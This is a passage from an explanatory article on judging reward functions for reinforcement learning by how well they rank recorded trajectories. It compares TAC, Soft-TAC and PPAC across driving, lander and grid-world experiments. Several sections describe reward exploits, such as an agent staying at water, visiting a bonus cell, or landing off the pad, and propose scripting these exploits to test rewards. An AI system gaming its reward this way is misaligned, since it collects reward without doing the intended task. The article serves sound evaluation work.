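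| Gran Turismo, collisions in timid driving | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 0.086 |

Soft-TAC was clearly better than the other loss only in parts of the Gran Turismo experiment. Even there, the aggressive drivers trained with Soft-TAC didn't attempt more overtakes or finish higher than the others. In the first three tasks, agents trained with either loss performed well short of those trained on the existing reward.

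Cross-entropy and Soft-TAC differ most in how they treat a pair that the reward gets badly wrong. Cross-entropy keeps a strong gradient towards correcting the pair, while Soft-TAC's gradient nearly vanishes. With α = 1 and a gap of 5 in the wrong direction, Soft-TAC's gradient is 1 − tanh²(5), or about 0.0002, compared with 1 for a tied pair. This helps when the label is a mistake. In the fast-driving task, a few pairs that the reward couldn't fit held the weight for progress at about 0.5 under cross-entropy, while Soft-TAC raised it to about 7. But if the pair is wrong because the reward strongly favours a crash, Soft-TAC would barely correct a serious fault.

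The experiments also show that rewards with similar scores can lead to very different success rates. The ten Lunar Lander rewards learned with cross-entropy all had a TAC between 0.80 and 0.85. Their success rates had a mean of 0.50 and a standard error of 0.167, which is possible only if five rewards led to success practically every time and five practically never. If the TAC scores were computed on the same pairs used to learn the rewards, they were probably too high.

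For fast driving, TAC was 0.97 with Soft-TAC and 0.965 with cross-entropy. That is a difference of only a few pairs among 1,429, yet the lap times differed by seven seconds. Raising the weight for progress changed what the agents learned while hardly changing the order of the recorded laps.

The rewards for timid driving had negative scores, between −0.24 and −0.32, although the agents did drive more timidly than those trained on the default reward. Learning could change only the weights for overtaking and collisions, and neither could fall below zero. The overtaking weight ended at zero, so a better fit probably needed a penalty for overtaking. The researchers also picked the most timid policies from each training run for evaluation, under every reward. The negative scores show that the rewards still ordered most pairs wrongly, but they don't show that learning changed the weights in the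 wrong direction.

### A perfect score for a flawed reward

Wang and colleagues found a more basic problem when they tested TAC on flawed rewards. They made these by adding a bonus for an unrelated second goal to a task's true reward. In DoorKey, the grid world with a key and a door, the bonus was for visiting a distracting cell. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal runs forward, the bonus was for keeping the animal's body at a certain height. TAC gave a perfect score of 1 to the true reward, a version with potential-based shaping, and the versions with a small and a large bonus.

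Their own measure, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), did separate them. It works as follows:

1. Estimate from the preferred trajectories how valuable each action is to an expert.
2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Improve this policy in small steps towards the expert, and keep several policies of increasing quality.
4. Run each policy from the recorded start states and rank the policies by average return under the candidate reward.
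5. Compute Spearman's rho between this ranking and the known order of the policies, and average it over the start states.

The table also includes a variant that takes its policies from successive stages of imitation training.

| Reward | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah | Imitation variant, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| True reward with shaping | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
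| Small bonus for a second goal | 1 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

The choice of pairs seems to explain why TAC was 1 for all four rewards. Every pair compared a trajectory from a fully trained agent with one from a half-trained agent, and all four rewards ordered every pair correctly. Tau-a, gamma and any weighted tau would also have been 1, because there were no errors to count. Wang and colleagues instead blame TAC's reliance on pairwise comparisons, which they consider too coarse to separate good rewards from moderately good ones.

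The imitation variant supports this explanation. It differs from PPAC only in the policies it uses, and both compute Spearman correlation, yet it gives the large bonus 0.95 in HalfCheetah where PPAC gives 0.52. The published comparison doesn't test TAC on pairs from PPAC's policies, but TAC would have fallen below 1 there whenever Spearman's rho did, because both equal 1 only when the two orders match exactly.

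PPAC needs an environment in which to run the policies, whereas TAC needs only recordings. PPAC also assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an optimal expert, and it does not collect the stakeholder's judgements of intermediate behaviour. Its series ends at the expert, so an exploit that earns more than expert behaviour may never appear in it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score validates a reward only for behaviour the supplied trajectories cover. They also judged the measures by whether the scores separated the rewards in the intended order. But an agent trained with the small bonus might still go straight to the goal, in which case a score of 0.64 would be too low.

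### When higher agreement came with worse agents

An earlier experiment found rewards whose order by score was the reverse of their order by training results. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, learned rewards from videos of differently shaped agents pushing blocks into a goal zone, then used them to train an agent with a new shape. They also computed Kendall's tau between each learned reward and the true reward on 400 recorded attempts by the new agent.

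One method, XIRL, rewards the agent for getting closer to images of the finished task. When XIRL learned from a mixture of good and bad videos, its reward had a tau of 0.61, but agents trained on that reward failed to bring even one block near the goal. A classifier trained to recognise the finished task also had a tau of 0.61 and produced poor agents. XIRL-Buckets, which first groups the videos by quality, had a tau of only 0.52 but produced much better agents.

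Mattson and colleagues suggest that a reward can agree well overall and still be wrong in a small but critical region. In a likely example from their plots, the reward XIRL learned from mixed videos rose sharply at the end of a failed attempt, as if the agent had finished the task. Still, the two rewards with the highest tau values in the experiment, 0.80 and 0.78, both produced good agents.

A newer comparison gives both kinds of result. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, which learns a reward from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The paper compares R4 with four other methods on simulated robots and reports TAC against the true reward for three tasks.

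| Method | Walker: TAC | Walker: final return | Cheetah: TAC | Cheetah: final return | Humanoid: TAC | Humanoid: final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0.72 | 737 | 0.60 | 748 | 0.63 | 537 |
| QPA | 0.65 | 627 | 0.81 | 502 | 0.15 | 6 |
| SURF | 0.54 | 367 | 0.84 | 496 | 0.16 | 5 |
| PEBBLE | 0.47 | 246 | 0.88 | 464 | 0.35 | 30 |
| RbRL | 0.26 | 77 | 0.02 | 111 | −0.01 | 5 |

For the walker, TAC ranks all five methods in the order of their final returns. For the humanoid, it identifies the only method that worked. For the cheetah, it correctly ranks RbRL last but reverses the order of the other four.

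The cheetah result may be partly due to which trajectories were scored. Kharyal and colleagues computed TAC on trajectories from training, apparently using each method's own run. If so, an agent that learns quickly produces many good trajectories that are hard to tell apart, so fewer of its pairs are easy to rank. If a reward only separates good trajectories from poor ones, its expected tau is 0.50 when half of the trajectories are good, but 0.18 when 90% are. To compare candidates fairly, a practitioner should score them all on the same trajectories.

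### Choosing the trajectories

The sample needs varied behaviour, including different kinds of mistake. For Lunar Lander, Muslimani and colleagues recorded agents trained on several reward functions. Recordings from different stages of a single training run are easier to collect, but they may show the same attempt at different levels of skill.

The set also needs several levels of quality. The flawed rewards in DoorKey scored 1 on a set made only of expert and half-trained behaviour. Saving an agent at five or six stages of training, or adding random actions to a good policy, supplies the levels in between. The stakeholder should still rank the results, because more training or less noise doesn't guarantee better behaviour. When Wang and colleagues assumed that policies got worse as they added noise, even the true reward scored 0.83 in DoorKey.

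A near-miss tests the details of a reward because it resembles a good trajectory but goes wrong in one respect, such as a car that arrives on time after running a red light. In Lunar Lander, the reward's term for a safe landing doesn't depend on the pad, and agents trained with Soft-TAC landed safely outside it 14% of the time. Comparing a smooth landing just beside the pad with a rougher one on it would show whether the reward gives the pad enough weight.

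Practitioners usually have to create examples of suspected exploits deliberately. They can go through the reward term by term, ask how an agent could collect the points without doing the task, and script that behaviour in a simulator. In Hungry-Thirsty, the agent would stay at the water, and in DoorKey, it would visit the bonus cell and never reach the goal. Each exploit should be compared with both a clumsy and a good attempt at the task, since staying at the water outscored only the clumsy one. Practitioners also need to check the results for exploits separately, because one badly misplaced trajectory in a long list barely lowers the overall agreement score.

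After training, the practitioner should run a second check by recording the trained agent and having the stakeholder rank the new trajectories among the old ones without seeing their returns. If the agent behaves badly, comparing its return under the candidate reward with that of good recorded trajectories from the same start helps to locate the fault. If the agent's return is higher, the reward function assigns a higher return to the bad behaviour than to the good. If it is lower, training failed to find behaviour that the reward function already ranks higher. This second fault probably explains the Hungry-Thirsty agents that hardly ever ate, which earned at most about 40 of the 91 points available. A different learning algorithm or a change in the reward for mediocre behaviour might help them.

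Any bad behaviour found this way should be added to the sample for the next version of the reward. That version then needs its own trained agent and new recordings, because once one exploit is fixed, another can earn the most reward.
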